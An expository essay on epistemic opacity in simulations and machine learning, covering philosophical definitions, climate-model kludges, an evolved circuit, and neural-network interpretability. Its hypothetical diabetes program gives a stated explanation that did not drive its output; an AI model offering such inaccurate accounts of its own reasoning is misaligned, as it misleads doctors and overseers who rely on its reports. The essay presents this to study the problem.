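# Epistemic opacity: can systems with reliable outputs offer inspectable reasons?

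## What is epistemic opacity?

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know or cannot understand its relevant steps. The process may still give excellent results. The philosopher Paul Humphreys popularized the term in the philosophy of science in 2004, when he used it to describe computer simulations. Philosophers have since applied it to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples.

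Sullivan (2022) discusses a typical case from medicine, a model that predicts schizophrenia, severe diabetes and many other conditions more accurately than competing models, and is more opaque as a result. In a stronger, hypothetical version, a hospital runs a program that reads patients' records and flags those who will develop diabetes within a year. Of every hundred patients it flags, ninety-seven develop the disease in that time. The engineers can print out every number inside the program, and the doctors have watched it succeed for years, yet nobody at the hospital can say why it flags one patient and not another. The program is reliable, meaning that it tends to give correct outputs over a stated range of cases (here, this hospital's patients). Philosophers disagree about how to describe what is missing.

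### Humphreys's definitions

Humphreys began with computer simulations, which follow a mathematical model forward in time, step by step, usually because nobody can solve the model's equations with pen and paper. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he called the path from a simulation's first state to its last opaque because nobody can directly inspect and verify most of the steps along it. Beisbart (2021) examines this passage closely in *Opacity thought through*.

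Climate models illustrate the scale of the problem. Some simulate 400 years of climate in thirty-minute steps, or about seven million steps, each involving a great many calculations. A patient person could check any one of those calculations, but not all of them.

Humphreys (2009) gave the general definition five years later, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it, so one unknown element is enough. Opacity is also relative to a person and a moment, so a process can be opaque to a student in September and clear to her by June. Opacity in this sense is very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) observes that the way a printer binds books is opaque to most readers, but this example is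 of little philosophical interest.

Humphreys therefore added a stricter notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of the process. Each element may still be knowable on its own. A person can easily do any one of the additions in a climate model run, but the run is essentially opaque to people because their lives are too short and their memories too small to take in all of them.

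Humphreys was answering the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He replied that before the 1940s, theoretical science could not automate the route from theory to application in a way that made parts of it completely inaccessible to humans. Scientists had long divided work among themselves, so that no one person understood the whole of a project. Humphreys acknowledged the parallel but thought that opacity in computational science has very different sources, because no *group* of people can reproduce or understand the process either. He used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the resulting problem of how people can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

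Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, offers a more practical version of the concept, in which a system is opaque when the person who has to decide cannot survey its steps "in a timely manner". On this reading, a program that auditors could trace in a year is still opaque to a doctor who has to decide during an appointment.

### Steps that nobody can survey

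Humphreys's 2009 definition depends mainly on the words "know" and "relevant", but he explained neither in detail. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) tried to make both precise. They treat a computation as an argument whose premises are the model's equations and starting conditions and whose conclusion is the output. The relevant elements are therefore the steps that justify the conclusion.

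To know those steps, a person first needs access to them, which she lacks if the machine produces and discards them faster than she can read. She must also be able to survey them, that is, to check each one against the rules. Their revised definition therefore makes a process opaque to someone who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification. The "and" is loose, since their discussion makes it fairly plain that the process is still opaque to a scientist who has a complete printout but no hope of checking it.

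Durán and Formanek took the idea of surveying from Thomas Tymoczko, who used it in 1979 to describe what the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem lacked. They count a justification as surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in finite time. Taken literally, this definition is far too broad, because every program that halts takes a finite number of steps. But they add that how long the justification and the check may be depends on the agent, so for humans a surveyable justification has to be short and clear enough for a person to check every step by hand.

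The number of steps a person has to check also depends on what she already understands. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works can treat it as a single step. If she knows the rest of the hardware equally well, a program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to her, even in machine code. A long enough program would still have too many steps for her to check, even if she understood every kind of step in it.

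The definition of essential opacity depends on what "impossible" means. If it means logically impossible, nothing is essentially opaque, because a human being could check seven million steps without logical contradiction. If it means impossible given the essence of human beings, the definition needs a theory of that essence, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle. Durán and Formanek take the common-sense view that people act in finite time and space with finite minds, and that whatever they cannot survey under those conditions is essentially opaque to them. They concede that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque by this standard, and they answer the sceptic with computational reliabilism, the view that a process's reliability can justify belief in its results without a survey of its steps.

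### Checking every step without understanding

Beisbart accepts that this revision is clearer than the original, but he thinks it misses much of what makes a process opaque. His criticism of Humphreys starts with the verb "know". Knowing a computation could mean knowing that it takes place, what job it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or that its result is correct. Each reading gives a different notion of opacity.

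"Relevant" causes more trouble, because things are relevant *to* some purpose. If the purpose is the agent's own, we get the absurd result that the hospital program stops being opaque to any doctor who is not curious about it. The relevant elements could instead be the computations, but a simulation has no single natural division into computations, and Beisbart shows that both coarse and fine divisions cause difficulty. If theRELEVANT pieces are few and large, such as the state of the model at each of several dates, a scientist can know the result of every piece, so the simulation is not opaque. Single additions are too numerous to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Humphreys remarked that ignoring some detail can improve understanding.

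Durán and Formanek avoid this dilemma, because no one can check the whole computation by hand, however it is divided. Beisbart objects that they have renamed a familiar problem. Engineers call the task of showing that a program solves its equations correctly *verification*. They have long known that they cannot do it by hand, so they run test cases with known solutions.

He then describes a super-scientist called Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She knows, for example, that a variable v rose above 1 at some step, and that one step earlier v was above 0.8 and two other variables each exceeded 0.1. She may still not grasp that the earlier values are the *reason* for the later one, or be able to tell what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong. She may therefore be unable to explain why the result came out as it did.

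Beisbart bases his own definition on this gap. He calls an application of a method opaque to the degree that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose, and he calls a method opaque to the degree that its typical applications are. He has in mind scientists who have built the simulation and just run it for the first time.

Knowing why a simulation produced a result is much easier than understanding why. HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, predicted a global-average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Nobody can explain that figure from the electrons in the hardware or the full sequence of computations, but a scientist can explain it from the climate's starting state, the equations that governed it, and the fact that the program solved them well enough. Beisbart follows the philosopher Alison Hills, for whom understanding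 an outcome also requires the ability to reason about nearby cases. Here that would mean estimating the figure under a different treatment of clouds, or saying what would have to change for it to be 0.32 metres, which no climate scientist can do unaided.

They could run the simulation again with the clouds changed, as climate scientists often do. Beisbart replies that reruns take too long. On one type of processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needs about four hours to simulate a month, so the run from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. He adds that the intuitions scientists gain from many reruns are mostly qualitative. The point about time is weaker for a program like the hospital's, where a doctor could alter a record and get a new answer in a second. If being able to rerun a program quickly amounted to understanding it, the hospital's program would be nearly transparent. One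 could insist that the person must have the understanding, not the machine she consults, but Beisbart leaves this open because the right question may be whether a scientist and her computer together understand.

### Degrees, and obstacles outside the observer

Beisbart defines opacity as a matter of degree. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that Humphreys's opacity also comes in degrees, although most philosophers discuss it as a yes-or-no property. One person can learn more about a process over time, two people can know different amounts about it at the same time, and one person can find some processes harder to understand than others. On this view, essential opacity also comes in degrees, but an agent can reduce it only as far as her nature permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents essential opacity as a different kind of obstacle from ordinary opacity,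 because it holds for every agent of the same nature and no change of circumstances removes it. The two descriptions are compatible, because an agent can reduce essential opacity without removing it.

San Pedro's main example is a pendulum. If its length is L and gravity has strength g, its angle θ obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

This equation has no solution in elementary functions, so people usually have a computer approximate the motion. For small swings, though, sin θ is almost equal to θ, and a physicist who makes that substitution gets an equation she can solve on paper. For a pendulum released from rest at angle θ₀, the solution is θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t). San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge has turned an opaque process into a transparent one, and that computer simulations are therefore not *necessarily* opaque to people.

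A critic may say that the formula is no longer a computer simulation. San Pedro answers that simulation, broadly understood, includes choosing and simplifying the model. He also concedes that the opacity might move into the expert's know-how instead of disappearing. The physicist gains transparency only by restricting the formula to small swings. At 0.1 radians, about six degrees, θ and sin θ differ by less than 0.2 per cent, but at one radian they differ by nearly 19 per cent. Many real systems have no similarly simple case.

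All these accounts define opacity relative to somebody's abilities. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from an agent's limitations nor responds to changes in them, and so has some other explanation. He distinguishes "agent-neutral" from "agent-independent" instances. A possible illustration is a program that draws random numbers from a physical source, uses them and keeps no record. Greater ability would not help an observer who arrived afterwards to reconstruct the run. Humphreys's definition would still classify the run as opaque to that observer, but would wrongly attribute the opacity to the observer's limitations. Keeping a log would solve the problem, whereas training the observer would not.

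### Three kinds of reason

People often express the worry about opacity by asking whether a system can give reasons. The word "reason" can mean at least three things, and the hospital program illustrates how a system can have reasons in one sense but not another.

Suppose the program also answers questions in English. It flags a 52-year-old woman, and eight months later she develops diabetes. When her doctor asks why it flagged her, the program cites her weight and her father's diabetes, but neither affected the output. It flagged her because of the *number* of blood-sugar tests in her record, six in a year. Doctors order repeated tests when they already suspect diabetes, so the number of tests predicts the disease rather well. The test results were also in her record, but they had almost no effect on the output. They had risen steadily towards the diagnostic threshold, which would have given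 any doctor who read them good grounds for the same prediction.

The count of tests is the **operative reason**, the part of the system that produced the output. The rising results are a **supporting reason**, a consideration that shows the output is correct, whatever produced it. Her weight and her father's illness make up the **stated reason**, the explanation the system gives when someone asks for one.

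Whether the program can give reasons depends on which kind the doctor wants. It can give a stated reason instantly for every patient. A supporting reason exists for this patient, and the doctor can check it without knowing anything about the program, but she had to find it herself. Nobody at the hospital has the operative reason. The answer for one kind of reason doesn't determine the answer for the others, and a fluent reply on the screen is poor evidence that the operative reason is inspectable, meaning that someone other than the system can examine and check it.

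The operative reason matters most when conditions change. If the hospital starts to test every patient six times a year, the count will no longer separate the sick from the healthy, and the program will flag both alike. A doctor who had relied on the stated reason would have no warning of this. The supporting reason would not help her foresee it either, because it concerns one woman's blood and is as good after the change as before.

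The distinction also helps to sort the definitions above. In a simulation that works properly, the operative steps justify the result too, because each one derives the next state from the model's equations. This is why Durán and Formanek can treat the computation as an argument. In the hospital program, the operative steps don't justify the prediction. Someone with unlimited time could check every multiplication, find no mistake, and still learn nothing about whether the patient will fall ill. Beisbart asks why this outcome arose, which is a request for the operative reason and the more useful question for machine learning.

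### Neural networks in brief

Looking for operative reasons usually means examining a neural network, the kind of program behind most current machine learning. *Explainability of Algorithms* (Páez, 2025) describes such networks as processing large volumes of data in parallel through many hidden layers of connected nodes. The layers are called "hidden" only because they lie between the input and the output. Each node, or unit, does a little arithmetic.

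One unit in the hospital program might receive three numbers on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.8 for the number of tests, 0.3 for the blood-sugar level and 0.5 for age. The unit multiplies each number by a **weight**, which sets how much that input counts and in which direction. With weights of 2, 0.1 and −0.4, the products are 1.6, 0.03 and −0.2, which add up to 1.43. Many networks then apply a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The result goes to units in the next layer, which do the same with their own weights, until the last layer produces the prediction. A large network may have billions of weights.

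The weights, including the 2, come from **training**, not from an engineer's choice. The engineers start with random weights and feed in old patient records with known outcomes. A training program measures how far each prediction was from the truth, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times. The changes are chosen only to reduce the error, so if the count of tests is the easiest guide to diabetes, training will give it a large weight whether or not a doctor would approve.

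Weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers that the units compute differ from patient to patient. An **activation** is the list of numbers that the network computes at one point while processing an input. If the unit above has two neighbours in its layer, the layer's activation for this woman might be (1.43, 0, 0.62). Mathematicians treat such a list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Real layers have thousands of dimensions.

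Patients whom the network treats alike may lie close together in that space, or far along the same direction. A distinction of this sort that the network uses is an **internal category**. The hospital program might have one that corresponds roughly to "patients whose doctors are already worried". Nobody named it, and it need not match a category that people use.

One of the two basic tools researchers have for finding such categories is the **probe**, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. They could collect the activations for a thousand patients, note from other sources which patients had worried their doctors, and fit a formula that predicts the doctors' worry from the activations. If the formula works on new patients, the activations carry that information. The network might not use it, however, just as a patient's record can contain a telephone number that has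 no bearing on the diagnosis.

Researchers test for use with an **intervention**, a deliberate change to the activations to see how the output changes. They might run the woman's record again, changing only her activation by shifting it back along the "worried doctors" direction. If the flag disappears although her blood-sugar readings have not changed, they have evidence about the operative reason that neither the probe nor the program's own reply could have given them.

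## Why do some systems that give correct results resist explanation?

People relied on results they could not explain long before machine learning, and they still take some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Sometimes the only obstacle is secrecy, as when a company refuses to publish its code, or lack of training, as when a doctor cannot read code that an engineer could explain to her. In those cases somebody already has the explanation and could disclose or teach it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets both obstacles aside to study the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. That opacity has several causes, and further work can do more about some than others.

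### Too many steps to check

The Community Earth System Model, developed by scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and elsewhere, simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land, sea ice and rivers together. Models of this type are very large. *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) reports that a general circulation model, which simulates the movement of air and water around the globe, has several million lines of code. According to *Why imperfect climate models are more helpful than you think* (Yale Climate Connections, 2025), such code draws on dozens of scientific fields, and no individual scientist fully understands all of a model's workings.

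Each calculation is easy, but there are too many for a person to check. In one coarse version of the model's second release, CESM2, each column of air covers 1.9 degrees of latitude and 2.5 of longitude, so nearly 14,000 columns cover the Earth. The program updates the droplets and ice in every column's clouds every ten simulated minutes. A simulated century therefore takes about 5.3 million rounds, or more than 70 billion updates of single columns. A person who checked one update every second, without sleeping, would need more than 2,200 years. Each update is itself a long list of sums, and clouds are only one part of the model.

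Humphreys sometimes attributed this opacity to the speed of such computations. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing a climate model down would not help, because the number of steps would stay the same. Tracing one route through the program is not enough either, because some routes are very short. Someone who traces a route that ends immediately in an error message, for example, learns almost nothing about the rest of the program.

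Errors can survive unnoticed in code of this size. Creel describes CLASS and CAMB, two software packages that cosmologists commonly use. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a large astronomy project, used both to implement the same model. The results differed, and by comparing them the scientists found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, without surveying every step.

A complete survey of a climate model's steps would give the operative reason for a result and, as far as the equations are sound, a supporting reason too. But nobody, including the people who wrote the model, could complete such a survey, however much work they did. People have to rely instead on test cases and broader explanations in terms of winds and clouds.

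### Repairs without a theory

A large program is harder to explain when its parts lack a clear justification, and many do. Programmers call a quick fix that works but has no principled basis a "kludge" or "kluge". Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, gives an example from his childhood, when a family friend used his necktie to tie up a broken exhaust pipe during a night drive across the Alps. A mechanic who found the tie years later would have to know the story to understand why it was there.

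Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to gain what they call analytic understanding of complex climate models. A scientist has this understanding if she can say how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole model.

One argument starts from how a model's parts interact. A climate model cannot directly represent processes smaller than its grid cells, such as the formation of a cloud, so modellers replace them with simpler formulas, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls parametrization. These formulas affect one another as the model runs. Many contain adjustable numbers, which modellers set by checking the whole model's output. Lenhard's example is a number that controls how much moisture the air takes up, which modellers judge by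 results such as rainfall or tropical cloud cover.

Errors can then cancel out. Suppose the ocean part of a model makes the planet half a degree too warm, and a modeller adjusts the clouds until the global temperature is right. The clouds now cool the planet by half a degree too much. A colleague who later corrects the ocean will make the model half a degree too cold, and may well add another fix to compensate. Lenhard and Winsberg borrow the philosopher William Wimsatt's term "generative entrenchment" for the way later parts come to depend on earlier ones. After enough of these fixes, they say, nobody can assess a sub-model on its own.

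CESM2 contained something very like a kludge. A climate model's equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the warming it eventually produces if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Earlier versions of the model had an ECS between 2 and 4 °C, but CESM2's was more than 5 °C. CESM2 also made the last ice age too cold. Physical evidence suggests that the Earth about 21,000 years ago was between 4.4 and 6.8 °C colder than before industrialization, but the coarse version of CESM2 made it 9 °C colder.

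In *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause by restoring older cloud formulas one at a time. The old treatment of turbulence barely changed the simulated ice age cooling (8.9 °C), but the old formula for ice formation reduced it to 5.9 °C.

Zhu and colleagues also examined a limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud. Programmers had added it to stop an earlier version, which updated its clouds only every half hour, from creating too much ice. Later developers shortened the interval to ten minutes and wrote a new formula for ice formation, but nobody revised the limit. As a result, the new formula could add to the mass of ice in a cloud but not to the number of particles. When the researchers removed the limit and shortened the interval again, the ECS fell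 to about 4 °C.

Successes like this count against the claim that analytic understanding is impossible. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, points out that Lenhard and Winsberg themselves admit that scientists have traced some errors. Their examples of failure come from projects that compare many models from different institutions, so the failures may show only that no one knew enough about all the models, not that any single model is impenetrable. As a counterexample, O'Loughlin describes how scientists at NCAR ran their model nearly 300 times to learn why new emissions data made its surface temperatures too high, and traced the problem mainly to its simulated clouds.

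A defender could reply that the clouds went wrong only in combination with everything else, so nobody has shown how much of the error comes from them. O'Loughlin objects that this reply could be made against any diagnosis, whatever the evidence. The objection is fair, but cancelling errors remain a worry. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022), a conference abstract that discusses CESM2, warns that a repair to the clouds might work only because something elsewhere compensates for it.

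In later experiments with CESM2, an overlapping group of scientists adjusted another cloud process until the proportion of ice in the simulated clouds matched satellite observations. The clouds then amplified warming about as much whether or not the model let new ice particles form in them. The group concluded that the faulty limit had helped make the balance of ice and liquid more realistic, and that the high ECS might therefore be realistic too.

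The scientists have thus found much of the operative reason for the high figure, but they lack an agreed supporting reason that would show which figure is right. With kludges in general, the purpose of the fix is lost first. Whoever made the fix knew its purpose, and others can often recover it later from good notes or through patient testing. It is harder to show that the patched model deserves belief, because its parts may be right only in combination.

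### Selection by results

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit that nobody had designed. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose components a computer can reconnect by writing to the chip's memory. The circuit had to give one steady voltage for a tone of 1 kilohertz and another for a tone of 10 kilohertz. A clock to time the tones would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock, no parts outside the chip, and only 100 of the chip's cells. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

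Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes the search. A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit. The computer started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the chip in turn, played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured the output. If A₁ and A₁₀ are the average outputs for the two tones, the score was, apart from some calibration,

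|A₁ − A₁₀|,

the size of the difference between them. The computer kept the best string unchanged, made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings that had scored well, and began again. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit more or less copied the tone to the output. By generation 2,800, it separated the tones with some rapid glitches, and from about generation 4,100 Thompson could see no errors.

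He then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones affected the output. Only 32 of the 100 did. A few of these had no connected path to the output, so they must have influenced the other cells by some other means, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly only over the range of about 10 °C in which the search was run. When Thompson loaded it into a different area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance. The circuit evidently depended on physical details of one piece of silicon that do not appear in any wiring diagram.

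Later analysis explained some of the circuit's behaviour but made the rest more puzzling. The output settles within 200 billionths of a second after the input voltage drops, and its value depends on how long the voltage had been high. Yet the circuit appeared inactive in every measurement taken while the voltage was high. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

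Anyone with a frequency meter can confirm that the circuit's answer is correct, so a supporting reason is easy to find. But nobody, including Thompson, knows the full operative reason. Further research has revealed part of it and might reveal the rest, since the circuit is small and obeys ordinary physics.

Nobody had the reason to begin with because the search doesn't require anyone to understand the circuits. The score depends only on output voltages, so two circuits that produce the same voltages by different physical means get the same score, even if an engineer could explain only one of them. Each generation passes only strings of settings to the next. A complete log of the search would record which changes raised the score, but not why. When the search ends, a correct description of how the circuit works may not exist anywhere.

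As Thompson observes, no human can design a circuit on paper while keeping track of every physical interaction on the chip. Engineers therefore divide the circuit into parts they can understand separately, and restrict how the parts interact. Other people can understand the result largely because the designer had to. A search could use similar restrictions or reward simplicity, so selecting circuits by their results does not have to produce opaque ones. Saved ancestors can also help explain a circuit. The first circuit in the run to respond to frequency did so more crudely than the final one, by oscillating at one of two rates after each pulse. This gave the analysts a clue to how the final circuit worked, although they still had to construct the explanation themselves.

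### Techniques that improve without understanding

Some traditional techniques may have developed in a similar way. Bitter cassava contains compounds that release cyanide, and Tukanoan people in the Amazon make it safe through several days of grating, washing, waiting and boiling. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has used this example to argue that custom can preserve knowledge that no individual has. Poisoning from badly prepared cassava may take years to show, so a cook would have great difficulty working out which steps are necessary, but she can prepare it safely by following the custom.

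It is hard to establish what the inventors of an old technique understood, so Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues created a small tradition in the laboratory for *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). They asked people to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. Each person had five tries, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five. Fourteen chains passed on only this information. In fourteen others, each person also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked.

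A physicist can say what matters. If a balanced wheel of mass m rolls without slipping down a slope of angle α, its acceleration is

a = g sin α / (1 + I/mr²),

where g is the strength of gravity, r is the radius of the part that touches the track, and I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the wheel is to spin. Each weight adds to I its mass times the *square* of its distance from the centre, so moving a weight halfway in cuts its contribution to a quarter. An unbalanced wheel can also gain speed at the start if its heavy side begins high and falls forward. The participants thus had two separate effects to discover.

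The wheels became faster along the chains, but participants' understanding did not improve with them. When asked which of two wheels would be faster, people late in the chains did no better than people early in them. Written theories made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Most theories covered only one of the two effects, and people who inherited such a theory tended to explore that effect and neglect the other. Every wheel was tested on the track but the theories were not, so people could pass on a poor theory along with a fast wheel.

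Unlike Thompson's computer, which altered its strings blindly, the participants chose what to try, presumably with some idea in mind. The experimenters had also made the problem easy by deciding what could move and reporting an exact speed after every try. Someone improving a canoe has to guess which features matter and may have to wait for a storm to find out, so understanding may be much more useful to her. Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, argue that technology accumulates because people can reason about the physical properties of objects. The wheel experiment does not refute them, but it shows that performance on a small problem can improve without a matching improvement in understanding. The participants did not know why some wheels went faster, but the experimenters did and could have explained it in a short physics lesson.

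### Skill without words

Hatcheries need to know which day-old chicks are female, because only hens lay eggs, but most people can't tell the sexes apart. A professional sexer opens the vent under the chick's tail, looks inside for less than half a second and decides. Experts sort about a thousand chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent right, usually after years of practice. Philosophers often cite them, with slight exaggeration, as people who know something without being able to say how. Sexers know where to look, and manuals describe the small bump, or bead, they look for. But the bead varies a good deal, and the experts had trouble stating a simple rule that covered the variations.

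In *Sexing day-old chicks*, the psychologists Irving Biederman and Maggie Shiffrar (1987) reported a rule for telling the sexes apart. The genital bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. To locate the important region, they went through photographs with Heimer Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks over some fifty years. They then showed 18 photographs, including rare and difficult types, to people with no experience of chicks. These novices classified about 60 per cent correctly, when guessing would have given 50. After a short instruction on where to look and what shape to look for, they got about 84 per cent right. A group of professionals scored about 72 per cent on the same pictures.

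About a minute of instruction taught the novices a good part of what professionals learn through long practice, but it did not make them better sexers than the professionals. In a hatchery, experts handle live birds and meet mostly ordinary cases, and a beginner who was wrong about one chick in six would not be accurate enough to keep the job.

The rule gives a supporting reason, because the shape of the bead does indicate the chick's sex. It may also be the experts' operative reason, but their own word would not settle this, since people are often mistaken about how they make their choices. The pattern of errors is better evidence. After the instruction, the novices tended to struggle with the same pictures as the professionals, which had hardly been true before. This suggests that both groups were using the same feature, although a sufficiently unclear photograph would be hard to classify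 by almost any method.

The sexers couldn't adequately explain their judgments, but two outsiders found a reason without learning the trade. It helped that the reason was a single shape that anyone can see once someone points it out. Nobody has found such a simple explanation for how the 32 cells of Thompson's circuit work.

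## How does opacity in machine-learning models compare?

Particle physics is a good field in which to compare simulations with neural networks, because physicists use both, often on the same problem. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the ATLAS experiment simulates proton collisions and its own detector's response to them. The software involves about a million lines of code, too many for anyone to review. But physicists wrote each part for a purpose, usually from a model in physics, as Boge and Grünke point out in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*. The code specific to ATLAS simulations, about 250,000 lines, comes with some 70,000 lines of comments, so a physicist can usually look up what a number in the program stands for.

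Boge and Grünke contrast this with a network that Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained in 2014 to recognize signs of a hypothetical, heavier relative of the Higgs boson. Physicists usually look for such a particle by working out masses. If it decays into two others with energies E₂ and E₃ and momenta **p**₂ and **p**₃, its mass m satisfies

m² = (E₂ + E₃)² − |**p**₂ + **p**₃|²,

in units where the speed of light is 1. If the particle exists, the calculated masses should cluster around a certain value. A cluster therefore gives a supporting reason, and a physicist can explain why.

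Baldi's team trained several networks on 2.6 million simulated collisions. Some had one hidden layer and received basic measurements, such as momenta, along with the masses that physicists' formulas derive from them. A network with five hidden layers received only the basic measurements and did better than these. Training had evidently produced a more useful combination of the measurements than the formulas did, but nobody could look up what it was.

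The deep network had five hidden layers of 300 units each. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, there are 300⁵ routes through them, or about 2.4 trillion. Boge and Grünke think the number of routes is only part of the difficulty. Scientists repeatedly adjust a simulation themselves, whereas a training program adjusts a network's weights without their guidance, sometimes over tens of thousands of rounds. The finished weights do not show how they came about. Boge and Grünke therefore attribute the opacity of simulations to complexity, and that of networks partly to how they are trained.

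Most quantities in a simulation had a meaning before anyone ran it, unlike most numbers inside a neural network. But the difference is one of degree. Simulations also contain fitted numbers and kludges, and some parts of the ATLAS detector model are just formulas fitted to measurements. People also choose a network's size, its training data and the error that training should reduce.

A human expert's brain is harder to examine than a machine-learning model, because nobody can print out all its connections or run it again with one changed. Yet a doctor's colleagues can often check her reasons, because they share her categories. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives two explanations that a doctor might offer for a cancer diagnosis: a patch on the scan looks like a tumour, or the patient has the same symptoms as earlier patients who had cancer. Another doctor can check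 the first by looking at the patch and the second by reading the earlier patients' records.

Researchers have tried to explain networks' predictions in the second way, by tracing each prediction back to the training examples that influenced it most. Søgaard considers the results generally unreliable. Two networks that start with different random weights will be influenced by different examples, even if they are trained on the same data in the same order. Two medical students could also be influenced by different examples, but they could discuss the patch with each other.

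### Secrecy, skill and scale

In 2016, the researcher Jenna Burrell sorted the opacity of algorithms by its source. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists her sources as secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical knowledge, and scale and complexity. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque because its maker keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that the model would not be too complex for people to follow.

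Disclosure and teaching would not remove all of a large neural network's opacity. Burrell attributes the rest to a mismatch between optimization in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning", a phrase Creel quotes. Training can combine thousands of measurements in any way that reduces the error, including ways people have no word for.

### One network, three forms of transparency

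Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a skilled person with full access might have about a system. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm that the program follows as a whole. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in one run, with particular data on a particular machine. A person can have any of these without the others.

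If the hospital's diabetes program is a neural network, it involves two algorithms. The first is the training procedure, which the engineers chose and can write down in a few lines. The second is the rule that training produced and that the program applies to patients. The engineers cannot state this rule in any form shorter than the weights, so they have functional transparency for the training procedure but not for the rule.

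The engineers also have only partial structural transparency. They can follow one patient's record through every layer and confirm each sum. With an ordinary program, they would also map its parts and note what each one does. They could map every unit of a deep network too, but could say little about what each one does. Creel thinks such a map would be inadequate because the parts are so small, simple and numerous.

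Run transparency matters when something goes wrong with the data. Suppose the software at one clinic adds a new entry whenever somebody reprints a test result, so a patient who has had three blood-sugar tests appears to have had six. In the unit described earlier, the input for the number of tests rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and, with the other inputs unchanged, the total rises from 0.63 to 1.43, which may be enough to flag her. The model's weights and code are the same for every patient, so the engineers will not find the fault by reading them. They have to look at her record and find out how the clinic produced it.

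Creel's examples include telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the data. Another is a program that scores defendants partly by their earlier arrests, in a country where the police are more likely to arrest members of one race than another for the same crime. An engineer who discovers either problem understands something important about the results but may still know nothing about the rule that a network has learned.

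### How it learned and what it learned

In work after his paper with Grünke, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished two dimensions of opacity in deep networks. *How-opacity* is about how a network's function changes in response to data during training, and *what-opacity* is about what the network has learned by the end. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other, since someone with a complete record of training would still not know what the final weights represent.

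Doboszewski and Elder apply the idea to an example from cosmology. A team led by Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro trained a model on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter a universe contains from a single galaxy. Its estimates were accurate to within about 10 per cent. But when the team trained it on galaxies from one set of simulations, it failed on galaxies from the other, whichever set it was trained on. The model may have learned details peculiar to one simulation program rather than a general relation between galaxies and matter, which is hard to check because the network is opaque.

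Søgaard draws a similar distinction. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say in general why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how its weights resulted from the training data. In Creel's terms, both are failures of functional transparency.

To find what causes opacity, Søgaard takes a simple model that people can understand, adds one property of deep networks, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. One such model, the Naive Bayes classifier, could judge film reviews by counting how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews, then combining the figures for the words in a new review. In a 50-word review, four positive words might outweigh two negative ones. As reviews get longer, there are eventually too many words for anyone to keep in mind, so size alone makes the model inference-opaque. Size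 does not make the model training-opaque, because each figure is still a simple count that a person could check.

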